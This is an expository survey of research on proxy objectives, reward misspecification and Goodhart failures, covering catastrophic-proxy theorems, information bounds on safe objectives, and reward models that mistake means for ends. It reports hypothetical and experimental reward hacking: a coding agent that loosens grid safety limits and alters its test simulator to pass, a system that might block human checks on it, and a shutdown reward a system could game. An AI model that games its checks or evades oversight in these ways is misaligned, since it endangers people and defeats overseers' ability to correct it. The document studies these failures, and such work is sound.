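At first the proxy is a good guide, because the first two goods really are in short supply. By the third row the person is back where she started. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.04 and costs her 9.2 in true utility. As the omitted goods approach zero, her utility falls without limit. (The example satisfies the compactness condition if each attribute is the logarithm of the amount, which can fall without limit.)

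A weak machine that ran out of ways to shift resources at the second row would look like a complete success, but a stronger one with the same proxy would keep shifting them. The floors are fixed in the model, but in practice they depend partly on what a machine can do. A recommender that only reorders posts can do only limited damage to a community, and a system with more kinds of influence could presumably do more.

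The model also assumes that attributes always compete for resources. The discussion of *On the fragility of values*, an essay on Yudkowsky's claim, includes the objection that things nobody maximises can still appear in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does. If healthy workers produce more of what a machine maximises, keeping them healthy serves its proxy even though the proxy omits their health. This protects the workers only as long as the machine needs them, and a more capable machine might no longer need them.

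### Avoiding impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the machine to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The proxy can then be the true utility function with those values filled in, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But this restriction can rule out much of the possible improvement. In the example with four goods, the last two would stay at 40 units each, and the other 20 units are already divided as well as they can be, so the machine could not improve anything.

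Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it would be hard for a machine to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Doing so may also be undesirable. If the height of a growing tree is one of the omitted attributes, the machine will have to keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant.

The second remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at fixed intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. This isn't enough by itself, because before the first check a machine could destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. If she has to guard against the worst possible machine, her best policy is to switch it off immediately.

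Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for one in the proxy. The person should then put the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy, because any sufficiently small move that raises that proxy will also raise her true utility.

In the example, a good's sensitivity is one divided by its amount. At the start it is 0.1 for the first two goods and 0.025 for the others, so counting the first two is correct. When all four reach 25, the sensitivities are equal and she should stop the machine.

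The guarantee can also stop holding before the process reaches the best state. Suppose the amounts are 10, 10, 10 and 70, and the proxy can count two goods. Three goods tie for the highest sensitivity, so whichever two of them she picks, the machine might take resources from the third instead of the plentiful fourth. Utility in this state is 11.2, well below the possible 12.9. The process does converge on the best state if the remedies are combined, so that the proxy counts only the most and least sensitive attributes, the machine holds the rest constant, and the person updates the proxy after each step. Starting from 10, 10, 40 and 40, this takes two rounds.

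These guarantees require the person to know which attributes matter most at the margin in every state the machine reaches. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that knowing this requires measuring true utility, and people use proxies because they can't measure it. The machine also has to change the world slowly enough for her to react, and it must not interfere when she changes its proxy. A system far more capable than its designers is likely to make both requirements hard to meet, because it may change a great deal between two checks and may be able to prevent the next check.

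Neth considers a less demanding alternative, in which people only have to notice when things are getting worse overall and stop the machine. This needs no list of attributes. But harm may appear long after the machine has caused it, and a decline may have some other cause.

### Does overoptimisation need unlimited losses?

Neth also thinks the compactness condition doesn't identify when proxies do harm. In his example, utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20. A machine that maximises x alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. This is a loss if it starts from (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it starts from (2, 2), where utility is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The theorem guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough, and here the floor at zero stops the machine from lowering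 y further.

The condition is too strong in another way, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compressing utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states makes compactness fail, but the machine does exactly what it did before and people are just as unhappy with the result.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. When it holds, a machine that fully optimises the proxy leaves people worse off than when it started, because it drives omitted features to their minimum. The condition holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). It depends only on which states are better than others, so nobody has to put numbers on value.

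This result makes the danger of omission more plausible, because the danger no longer depends on unlimited losses. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. Some loss of significance per paper might be worth accepting for more papers, but no number of insignificant papers would make up for having no significant ones. The result still describes only where optimisation ends, and Neth notes that it does not show how soon the harm begins.

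Neth's remaining criticism is that omission is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. A proxy might include every feature but combine them in a simpler way, such as adding them up without knowing how much each one matters. Or it might measure something that is only correlated with what people want. The theorem that omitted attributes end at their floors doesn't apply to a proxy that omits nothing, but it extends to some correlated proxies because its proof doesn't use the assumption that people value what the proxy counts.

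### Counting everything at the wrong rates

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that omit nothing. They imagine researchers who train an agent and can guarantee that its value function g resembles the human value function f in some specified way. The researchers then deploy the agent, which becomes steadily more powerful.

They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a power k, a value function g and a starting probability distribution over all states of the world, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four requirements:

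- with k = 0, the distribution stays as it was;
- the average of g never falls as k rises;
- as k grows without limit, the probability that g exceeds any given level below its maximum approaches 1;
- the average of g approaches its maximum.

The last two are equivalent when g is bounded. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

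A value function g is η-catastrophic for f if, for every optimiser and starting distribution, the average of f ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. It is simply catastrophic if η is the lowest value that f takes or approaches. This definition is demanding because it excludes value functions that ruin the world under some optimisers but improve it under others.

In Cross and colleagues' attribute model, f and g both rise with every attribute, but at different rates. They call such a g a tradeoff proxy. Suppose the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded. Fully optimising a tradeoff proxy then always leads to a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. For any point on the frontier, including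 the worst, they can construct a tradeoff proxy whose only maximum is there.

Suppose a system buys the same four goods, with a floor of one unit each, and values the first at 1.1 per unit and each of the others at 1. Its objective includes everything people value, and its weights differ by only 10 per cent. But the ninety-seventh unit of a good is worth as much to it as the first, so it buys 97 units of the first good and one of each of the others. True utility is 4.6, lower than the 7.8 that people got from a proxy that ignored two of the goods.

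If the system had instead used logarithms, with twice the correct weight on the first good, it would have bought 40 units of that good and 20 of each of the other three, for a utility of 12.7 out of a possible 12.9. Even ten times the correct weight would have left utility at 10.5. In this example, wrong weights do much less damage than the wrong shape of utility function.

*On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that a system maximising the sum of people's full utility and some foreign utility would still produce a good world if the two were suitably scaled. Values are therefore reasonably robust once someone has defined them completely, but fragile while someone is still trying to define them, which is the stage a narrow learner is always at.

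The attribute model does limit the damage. An agent can reach the worst state of all only if there is a feasible combination of attributes such that every other feasible combination has more of at least one attribute and less of at least one other. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". Their restaurant agent shows a more ordinary failure. It learns to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but under some proxy for the tradeoff between them, it would sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

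### One wrong state among many

Cross and colleagues' other two models drop attributes and instead limit how often g and f may differ. In the finite model, both functions assign each state a value from 0 to 1, and they may differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is large enough to let the functions differ on one state, which means at least one divided by the number of states.

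Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches. People value the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9. If only the second train turns, the value is 0.7, and if only the first turns, it is 0.4. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1, so a strong enough optimiser will always choose the crash.

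If people do regard some states as perfect, the agent has to make more mistakes to be catastrophic. Suppose people valued both trains going straight at 1. An agent that wrongly rated the crash at 1 would then rate the two options equally, and some optimisers would choose the safe one. To be catastrophic by the strict definition, the agent must also underrate the perfect state, which makes two mistakes. In general, when f takes at least three different values, the agent must make one more mistake than there are perfect states. This protection relies on a shared scale with a maximum of 1. If the agent could rate the crash at 2, one mistake would again be enough.

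With four states, one error is a quarter of the world. In a larger world, a single error can stay hidden for much longer. Twenty switches have about a million settings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people's values for these settings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and that the agent agrees with every one of them except for a single crash, worth 0, which it rates at 1. The Boltzmann optimiser, starting with all settings equally likely, gives these results:

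| Power k | Probability of the crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about one in a million | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Someone who tested this agent at a power of 50 would see a system close to the best that people could hope for. Its values don't change between the second row and the last. This is a simple example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is almost perfect and there is almost no warning before it fails.

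The result is worse in the continuous model, where a state is a point in a bounded space with any number of dimensions, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers can guarantee that when they sample states at random, g and f differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that however small α and β are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic proxy meets this guarantee.

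The proof constructs one by first trimming the highest and lowest parts of f, by less than the tolerance, so that no state scores a full 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at one of the states people consider worst. A second spike, down to 0 somewhere else, keeps the values ranging from 0 to 1. Both spikes can be narrow enough for random sampling to miss them with any desired probability, but the first contains the only maximum, so a strong enough optimiser will end up there. If a spike took up a billionth of the sampled space, a test on a million random states would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

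### Whether training would find such proxies

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they do not show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned with people.

They considered estimating the probability with a simplicity prior, which treats a value function as more likely if a shorter computer program can produce it. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. But the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine), and this choice can make the probability of any function as large or as small as one likes. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the same problem for a theory of prediction that uses such priors,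 and notes the reply that different priors converge as data accumulate. That reply is weaker here because the spike lies where the data are least likely to fall.

Simplicity is a reasonable argument against a strange spike in an otherwise accurate value function, but a much weaker one against tradeoff proxies. The system that valued four goods at constant rates had a simpler objective than people do, and within a small range of amounts, constant rates would have fitted people's choices well. A narrow learner trained in that range might easily adopt those rates. So the attribute model seems to describe the more likely mistake, even though the continuous model has the more alarming theorem.

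The definition of an optimiser also assumes that enough power will always find the maximum, but actual search methods can fail to do so. A method that improves its plans in small steps may never find an isolated spike, since nothing nearby leads towards it. If a method can find narrow regions, however, making them narrower gives limited protection. To put all its probability in a region that initially had a one-in-a-billion chance, a system needs a KL divergence of at least 20.7 nats. If better training made that chance a thousand times smaller, the system would need only another 6.9 nats.

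Limiting the error in every state would rule out the worst cases. Suppose g never differs from f by more than ε. The state the agent chooses scores at least as high on g as the state people like best, and each of these scores is off by at most ε, so people lose at most 2ε. With an ε of 0.05, the railway agent could not have rated the crash above 0.05 and would never have chosen it.

The Dovetail researchers doubt that anyone could secure such a limit in general, because a single narrow error in any part of the world would break it. People could secure one at a junction with two switches by checking all four settings, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. If the system can also reach states outside the railway, people have no complete list to check. Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should look at designs that limit optimisation itself, such as quantilizers, which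 choose at random from the better options.

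## How much information a safe fixed objective needs

If one wrong score can ruin an objective, designers could try to include more information about what people want. In March 2026 Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy proved a lower bound on how much information the objective would need. Their theorem covers outcome-based objectives, which score only the result, not the actions that led to it. Suppose designers fix such an objective in advance and it carries too little information about the true one. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent capable enough to maximise it fully will do worse, on average, than an agent that knows nothing about what people want.

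### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

An outcome in this model is the whole history of what the agent observes after it starts work. The true objective r* gives every outcome a score of at most 1. Designers cannot write r* down, so they supply a fixed proxy r̂ that also scores outcomes. The agent knows how likely each outcome is under every policy, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

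The designers know much less when they choose the proxy. They are unsure which environment the agent will meet and exactly what r* is, so the theorem describes average performance across the possibilities for both.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare this performance with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the average true score of the best policy someone could choose without knowing the actual environment or objective. The second, V̄, is the average true score when the fully capable agent maximises an objective chosen without any information about r*.

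The first baseline can be far higher than the second. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up to the theorem, uses the building game Minecraft to explain why so much can be lost in a world that people have shaped. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. An agent that presses buttons at random will hardly change it. But if the blocks ended up in an arrangement unrelated to anything the player wants, there would almost certainly be no city. A very capable agent with an unrelated goal might produce such an arrangement, though a clumsy one couldn't.

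Suppose 90 per cent of policies lead to safe outcomes, but only one in a thousand of the outcomes an agent could bring about is safe. Both can be true if most policies lead to one of the few safe outcomes, just as most ways of pressing buttons would not destroy a city. An agent that picks a policy at random is then safe nine times in ten, but one that picks an outcome at random, and is capable enough to find a policy that produces it, is safe only one time in a thousand.

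In the March paper, catastrophe means average performance below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the two baselines. A blind policy would stay above the threshold, so an agent that falls below it has done harm through its competence.

### The bound

The theorem measures information by the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the average number of bits by which seeing the proxy r̂ reduces uncertainty about the true objective r*. If the designers' knowledge reaches the proxy through a fixed-length message, that message must be at least that many bits long.

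The other ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could produce it. Its expected attainability is the average of this over all the environments the designers think possible. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome. If the agent's performance is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ b) / p

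where D(V† ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability b. The baseline term b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true score under the second baseline. (If no outcome scores below zero, V̄ alone will do.)

Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.001, and an attainability of one in a million. The KL term is

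0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

and dividing by one in a million gives about 4 million bits. The threshold is lenient. If safe outcomes score 1 and all others 0, an average of 0.5 means that half the outcomes are unsafe. A proxy that never led to an unsafe outcome would need about 10 million bits.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. The 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment could supply at most 300,000 bits, one for each choice between two answers. But any information about human preferences that a reward model inherits from its underlying language model also counts toward the four million. On these figures, a safe objective would require a lot of information, but not an unattainable amount. The March paper's claim that the requirement is prohibitive depends on much larger figures.

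### Why every safe outcome needs fallbacks

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, four bits of information are enough to pick out a safe one half the time. The designers need a million times as much information because they don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

In a simplified version of the proof, each outcome gets one of a million labels at random, and only the outcomes with one particular label are attainable in any given environment. The agent finds out which label that is and chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. The designers have to fix the scores beforehand, so they need a good outcome to score highest under each of the million labels, although the agent will use only one. Getting one label right takes about 4 bits of information and doesn't help with the others, because the true scores are independent.

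Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the practical example of a coding agent that works on power grid software and tries to reduce the number of outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which lowers the outage count. It also alters the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

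Once designers notice this trick, they can change the objective to forbid it, and according to the March paper, they can do the same for any single failure. But the agent then pursues the attainable outcome with the next-highest proxy score. Unless that outcome is safe, the change replaces one failure with another.

An outcome for this agent includes every future request from users, all the data the software takes in, and the logs from testing and use. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes as fallbacks.

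The terabytes look like an overestimate of what the theorem requires. Its KL term grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. At a threshold of 0.5, making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer adds about 5 bits. The term would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 16 trillion were safe. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all possible strings of that length, since nearly all of them are gibberish. But no real grid and its users would produce most of those strings, so we can learn little from them about the choices the agent faces.

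The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that r* is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Under this assumption, the outcomes an agent can bring about are, on average, no better for people than the ones it can't. The Minecraft paper gives a reason to doubt this when it notes that humans need oxygen, which is plentiful on Earth, because they evolved here. If people's values have partly adapted to their world, attainable outcomes will be better on average than arbitrary ones, and the proxy needs to specify less.

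### How much generalisation would help

A more important assumption is that the true scores of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that people dislike one blackout would then be no help in predicting whether they would dislike another that begins a minute later. No reward model could generalise in such a world, and the designers would have to supply the information for every entry on every list separately.

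Real preferences have far more pattern. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where the whole objective fits on one line: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for every other. There are far too many possible games to list, and any particular game is very unlikely to occur. But a player who only wants to win doesn't care which winning game occurs, and a strong enough player can often reach one of them.

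Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's second theorem allows for generalisation of this kind. It divides outcomes into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true score, and the scores of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest expected attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the agent's best chance of reaching some outcome in it.

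The effect can be enormous. Suppose each outcome is either attainable or not, with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable that doesn't depend on the others. With the same threshold and baseline term as before, the minimum information depends on the size of the groups like this:

| Outcomes in each group | Chance that at least one is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits |
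| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 42 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6 bits |

The March paper argues that generalisation probably won't lower this bound much. It considers a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group of any size is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the bound stays at 4 million bits.

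This assumption seems wrong for the power grid. People would value two histories equally if they differed only in whether it rains on a particular Tuesday in July, so both belong in the same group. But the agent doesn't control the weather, so it can attain at most one of them. Much of what makes a particular history unlikely is detail like this that nobody cares about, and grouping removes it from the information the objective needs.

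However, the second theorem also assumes that the groups are already known, so the 6 bits in the last row don't include the information needed to learn them. A model trained on a great deal of human writing probably groups familiar outcomes much as people do. It is much less certain to do so outside the training distribution, where a far more capable agent is likely to go. If the model put a grid with loosened safety limits in the same group as a well-run grid, it would generalise the mistake to every similar case.

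Assuming that outcomes have independent scores also obscures an upper limit on the information a safe proxy needs. A proxy cannot carry more information about r* than r* contains. In the follow-up, Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer with enough time could write the true objective as a computer program. If that program were a billion bits long, a safe proxy would never need more than about a billion bits, however many outcomes were possible. With independent scores, the program would need a separate entry for every outcome.

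The theorems show that a safe fixed objective would need an enormous amount of information if preferences had no pattern that a model could learn, and that it could need very little if a model learned the right pattern everywhere. Nobody has measured where real systems fall between these extremes. The theorems therefore don't establish that modern training methods can't produce a safe fixed objective, although according to the March paper, its results apply to any objective those methods produce. Other researchers don't seem to have published a reply yet.

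### The follow-up's revised baselines

The closest thing to a reply is the follow-up, in which Marklund and colleagues criticise their earlier definition of catastrophe. An early version of the March paper defined it by the performance of a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They now call this definition problematic because it assumes that such an agent would do terrible damage, when that depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious.

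They replace it with two new reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent, and orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. (Formally, it is the one with the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.) If V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, when

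V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅

In their toy example, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one especially good square and one especially bad one. Past human activity has left the world near the good square, and people keep moving it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. Orthogonal value is 0. Performance of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5, because people would lose half of what they had or would have gained. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than the baseline, but its degree of catastrophe is close to zero.

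Marklund and colleagues also object to Cross and colleagues' choice to measure catastrophe against the worst possible outcome. A capable and malicious agent would bring about that outcome, but the usual worry is about an agent pursuing something else. Clearing a rainforest is a catastrophe for the animals in it, but a much smaller one than deliberately torturing them would be.

The new definition doesn't change the arithmetic of the first theorem. When true scores are independent and identically distributed, every outcome chosen without information about r* has the same expected score, so the old and new lower reference points should be the same. The follow-up defines the danger more clearly, but someone still has to show that, outside this model, a capable agent with a poor proxy would end up anywhere near orthogonal value.

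### Waiting until the options are known

The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects the proxy later. The attainability factor exists only because designers fix every score before anyone knows what is attainable. If they could wait until the agent had found out which of the million lists applied, they would have to get only that list right, and the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to about 4.

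This quantifies how much a system could gain by consulting its users, as Christiano proposed. The March paper lists three ways continual learning could help: people can react to what they see the agent doing, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn about people's wishes from the environment. Van Roy illustrates the second with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The story might have ended well if the genie had noticed it was unsure and asked the king whether he meant food too.

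Asking questions reduces the information a system needs in advance only if the system asks before it does damage and gets the right answer. Midas could have answered a question about food, but an operator may not know which of two unfamiliar grid controller designs is safe.

### Goldilocks' law

The bound applies to an agent that knows its environment completely and maximises its proxy exactly. No real agent does either, and the theorem doesn't show how close an agent must come to that ideal before its performance falls below the threshold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's third theorem is about an agent that optimises less hard. They call it Goldilocks' law, because an intermediate amount of optimisation gives the best result.

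The agent starts by choosing at random among all the policies that tie for best in complete ignorance, which gives an average true score of V₀. It then shifts probability towards the policies that score higher on its proxy, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the original random choice. Developers use the same kind of penalty in RLHF. The number λ sets the proxy's weight relative to the penalty, so a higher λ means more optimisation pressure.

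The theorem guarantees that for any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within that budget and a λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the tied policies sometimes differ in true value once the actual environment and objective are known.

The proof constructs such a proxy by multiplying the true objective by a small number η (unrelated to the degree of catastrophe) and adding independent random noise. The smaller η is, the less information the proxy carries. Performance is V₀ when λ is zero, and as λ increases from zero, it initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the tied policies. Since that variance is positive, a small enough amount of optimisation must improve performance.

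Suppose two tied policies are worth 0.8 and 0.6, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.7. The variance is 0.01, so with η = 0.1, performance initially rises by about 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be very small.

The proof also doesn't identify where designers should stop. Performance rises at first, but where it peaks depends on the environment and on the true objective, which designers don't know. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in their experiments only because they had a gold model to stand in for the true objective.

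The theorem also doesn't show that an ordinary trained proxy would work. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true objective plus independent noise, much like the mild case of Goodhart's law, but a trained reward model's errors may not be independent. The theorem also doesn't apply if a single policy is best given no information about the true objective, because there are then no tied policies to choose between. When policies do tie, any policy outside the tied set gets an infinite penalty, so even a very high λ can only select among policies that already looked equally good. Designers who want a system to find a much better plan than anyone would have chosen blindly will need to let it search outside that set.

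Developers limit optimisation by keeping a system close to a base policy or by stopping its training early, but both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that continually learning preferences might avoid this trade-off. They have no theorem about when it prevents catastrophe, which is one of their two main open questions.

The other concerns networks whose parameters no longer change after training. Developers typically train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy the result. Such a network doesn't explicitly maximise any objective once deployed, so the theorems don't directly apply. It may still behave as though it were pursuing one, and that apparent objective may differ from the proxy the developers trained it on.

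## Subgoals learned from human behaviour

Christiano's narrow learner only needs to learn people's everyday subgoals, not a fixed score for every possible outcome. But people pursue most of these subgoals only as a means to something else, and a subgoal can stop serving that purpose when circumstances change.

### When a subgoal outlives its purpose

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this problem with Shah in an online discussion. Dai said he would stop valuing US dollars if he couldn't buy anything with them, and asked how a system that had learned to value dollars would detect that this had happened. Shah answered that it wouldn't by default. He said someone would have to work to keep the system aligned with what its user wanted, and that he knew of no research on the subject.

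Suppose a system has learned that its user's house is worth 300,000 dollars to her. The dollar then loses 99 per cent of its purchasing power, and a buyer offers 20 million for the house. The offer is a third less than the house is now worth to her, but the system would treat it as a very good deal because it still uses the old figure. A more capable system would find the buyer sooner and make the same mistake with her car. Dai asked whether the user would have to foresee the devaluation and supply new training data before it happened, or, if the system was supposed to ask her instead, what it should do while she was asleep.

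Shah hoped that the system could work out when it needed more data. He also imagined a milder change, where a person's priorities shift slightly and errors build up if nobody corrects them, but a short delay does little harm. In the meantime, the system could carry on as before. Where it was unsure, it could preserve option value by keeping open the choices its user might want later.

This is a reasonable answer for slow drift. But a system far more capable than its designers could itself cause sudden changes, for example by making something scarce plentiful.

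Dai also doubted that a narrow learner could preserve option value. Keeping options open looks simple to people because they know roughly what the options are for. He compared it to a large multiplication table, which is easy to extend if you know about multiplication but otherwise is a long list of unrelated facts. Shah replied that keeping options open is a good idea whenever you want to help someone but don't know what they want, though he conceded that over a short enough period it might be better to bet on the most likely goal. Dai answered that a narrow learner has no ready-made notion of helping someone, only a procedure for inferring goals from evidence.

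Dai found the same difficulty in the goal of acquiring resources. A system could learn a list of useful things and what each is worth in circumstances it has already seen. Such a list is fairly easy to learn but won't carry over to new circumstances. The system could instead learn the general concept of a resource, so that it could recognise a new one and decide what to give up for it. Dai didn't see how it could do this without at least a rough idea of what people would eventually use the resources for.

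Shah accepted that the system would need such an idea. It would know, for instance, that people don't want to die, that they want conscious experience to continue, and that they probably prefer happiness to suffering. It would use this knowledge to interpret their subgoals, but would not turn it into a function to maximise. Dai compared this to a human assistant who understands what the boss ultimately wants without trying to maximise it, and Shah thought the description came close. He also asked readers to treat most of what he had said as speculation.

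Checking subgoals against a person's ends therefore brings back part of the problem of ambitious value learning. A rough idea of her ends is enough to tell that collecting a worthless currency doesn't serve them. It is less likely to be enough when her ends conflict or when she has never formed a view, and Christiano hoped to leave those questions unsettled. Still, a system that uses its idea of her ends only to check a subgoal is much less likely to exploit errors in that idea than a system that maximises it.

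### How comparisons teach means as ends

Common training methods don't separate means from ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

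The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons is to show people two short stretches of behaviour and assume that they tend to prefer the one with more reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each stretch's total reward in place of a single score. But people also look ahead, so Marklund and colleagues assume that a person judges a stretch by its total reward plus the value of the state in which it ends. The value of a state is how much better than average things should go from there if someone acts as well as possible.

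They then consider a learner that has unlimited data but ignores the fact that people look ahead. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and together the comparisons link all the states. They prove that the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, so the learner treats everything people expect from a state as a benefit of being in it. More comparisons don't help, because the learner misinterprets every one in the same way.

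The formal example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

For example, suppose a woman loves concerts and hates queues. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day in the queue for tickets is worth −1, and a day at a concert is worth 103. On any ordinary day there is a 1 per cent chance that tickets go on sale. A full cycle takes 102 days on average, with 100 ordinary days, one in the queue and one at the concert. She gains 102 per cycle, an average of 1 a day, which is the best she can do.

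Once she is in the queue, she has avoided an average wait of 100 days, each of which would have left her 1 below her average. Being in the queue is therefore worth 100 more than an ordinary day, and being at the concert is worth 102 more. A learner that watches her choose will assign rewards of 0 to an ordinary day, 100 to the queue and 102 to the concert. A machine that maximises these rewards will keep her in the queue for ever, because that earns 100 a day while going to concerts earns about 2. By her own standards she loses 1 a day, which is worse than staying at home and as bad as any policy could be.

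The confusion doesn't have to be complete. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β as the share of value in the mixture, so that the learned reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. For the concert-goer, their formulas give these results:

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward for a day in the queue | Learned daily average from going to concerts | What the optimiser does | True daily average |
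|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 1.00 | goes to concerts | +1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | goes to concerts | +1 |
| 3% | 2.03 | 1.03 | keeps queueing | −1 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.98 | keeps queueing | −1 |

The switch happens at about 2 per cent, with no sign of it at lower percentages. If concerts were ten times rarer and about ten times better, 0.2 per cent would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in their three-state example, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst possible result once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

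They expect the same failure wherever two conditions hold. The first is that the states people care about most are hard to revisit. The second is that an agent can occupy, as often as it likes, other states that are unpleasant or useless in themselves but that people value for what follows. The best evidence outside the toy example comes from a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

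A more practical, though hypothetical, case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge to wash their hands for a minute, then for progressively longer. A system that learned from comparisons of these therapists' transcripts might come to value the short periods of resistance. A cured patient has no more sessions, so the system could get the most reward by repeatedly asking for one minute.

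Shutdown could go wrong in the same way. If people want a system to finish its work and switch itself off, a reward model may reward each step towards being switched off, and the system can receive that reward only while it stays on.

Marklund and colleagues prove severe harm only in the three-state example, though their theorem about what comparisons teach applies beyond it. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models, which won't be a neat mixture of reward and value. Nobody has measured how often the failure occurs in practice. A provider would notice a therapist that never cured anyone and correct it, although the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

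Christiano's kind of narrow learner, however, is meant to learn the means. The damage comes from maximising them as though they were ends, which is hard to avoid if a system pursues them "using all of its ingenuity", as he hoped. A friend who helped the concert-goer to queue would know when to stop, because the friend knows why the concert-goer is queuing.

### Rewarding progress, or modelling foresight

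One way to avoid this problem is to reward progress towards a goal rather than closeness to it. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available in the same state, so the best action always scores 0. For the concert-goer, waiting another day in the queue scores −2 if she could go in, and staying at home without looking for tickets scores −1. A machine that maximises advantage therefore takes her to concerts. Marklund and colleagues report that W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proved in 2024 that rewarding exact advantages leaves the best policies unchanged. In the same work, agents trained on a learned approximation did badly in a set of test environments, so the method seems to require nearly correct advantages.

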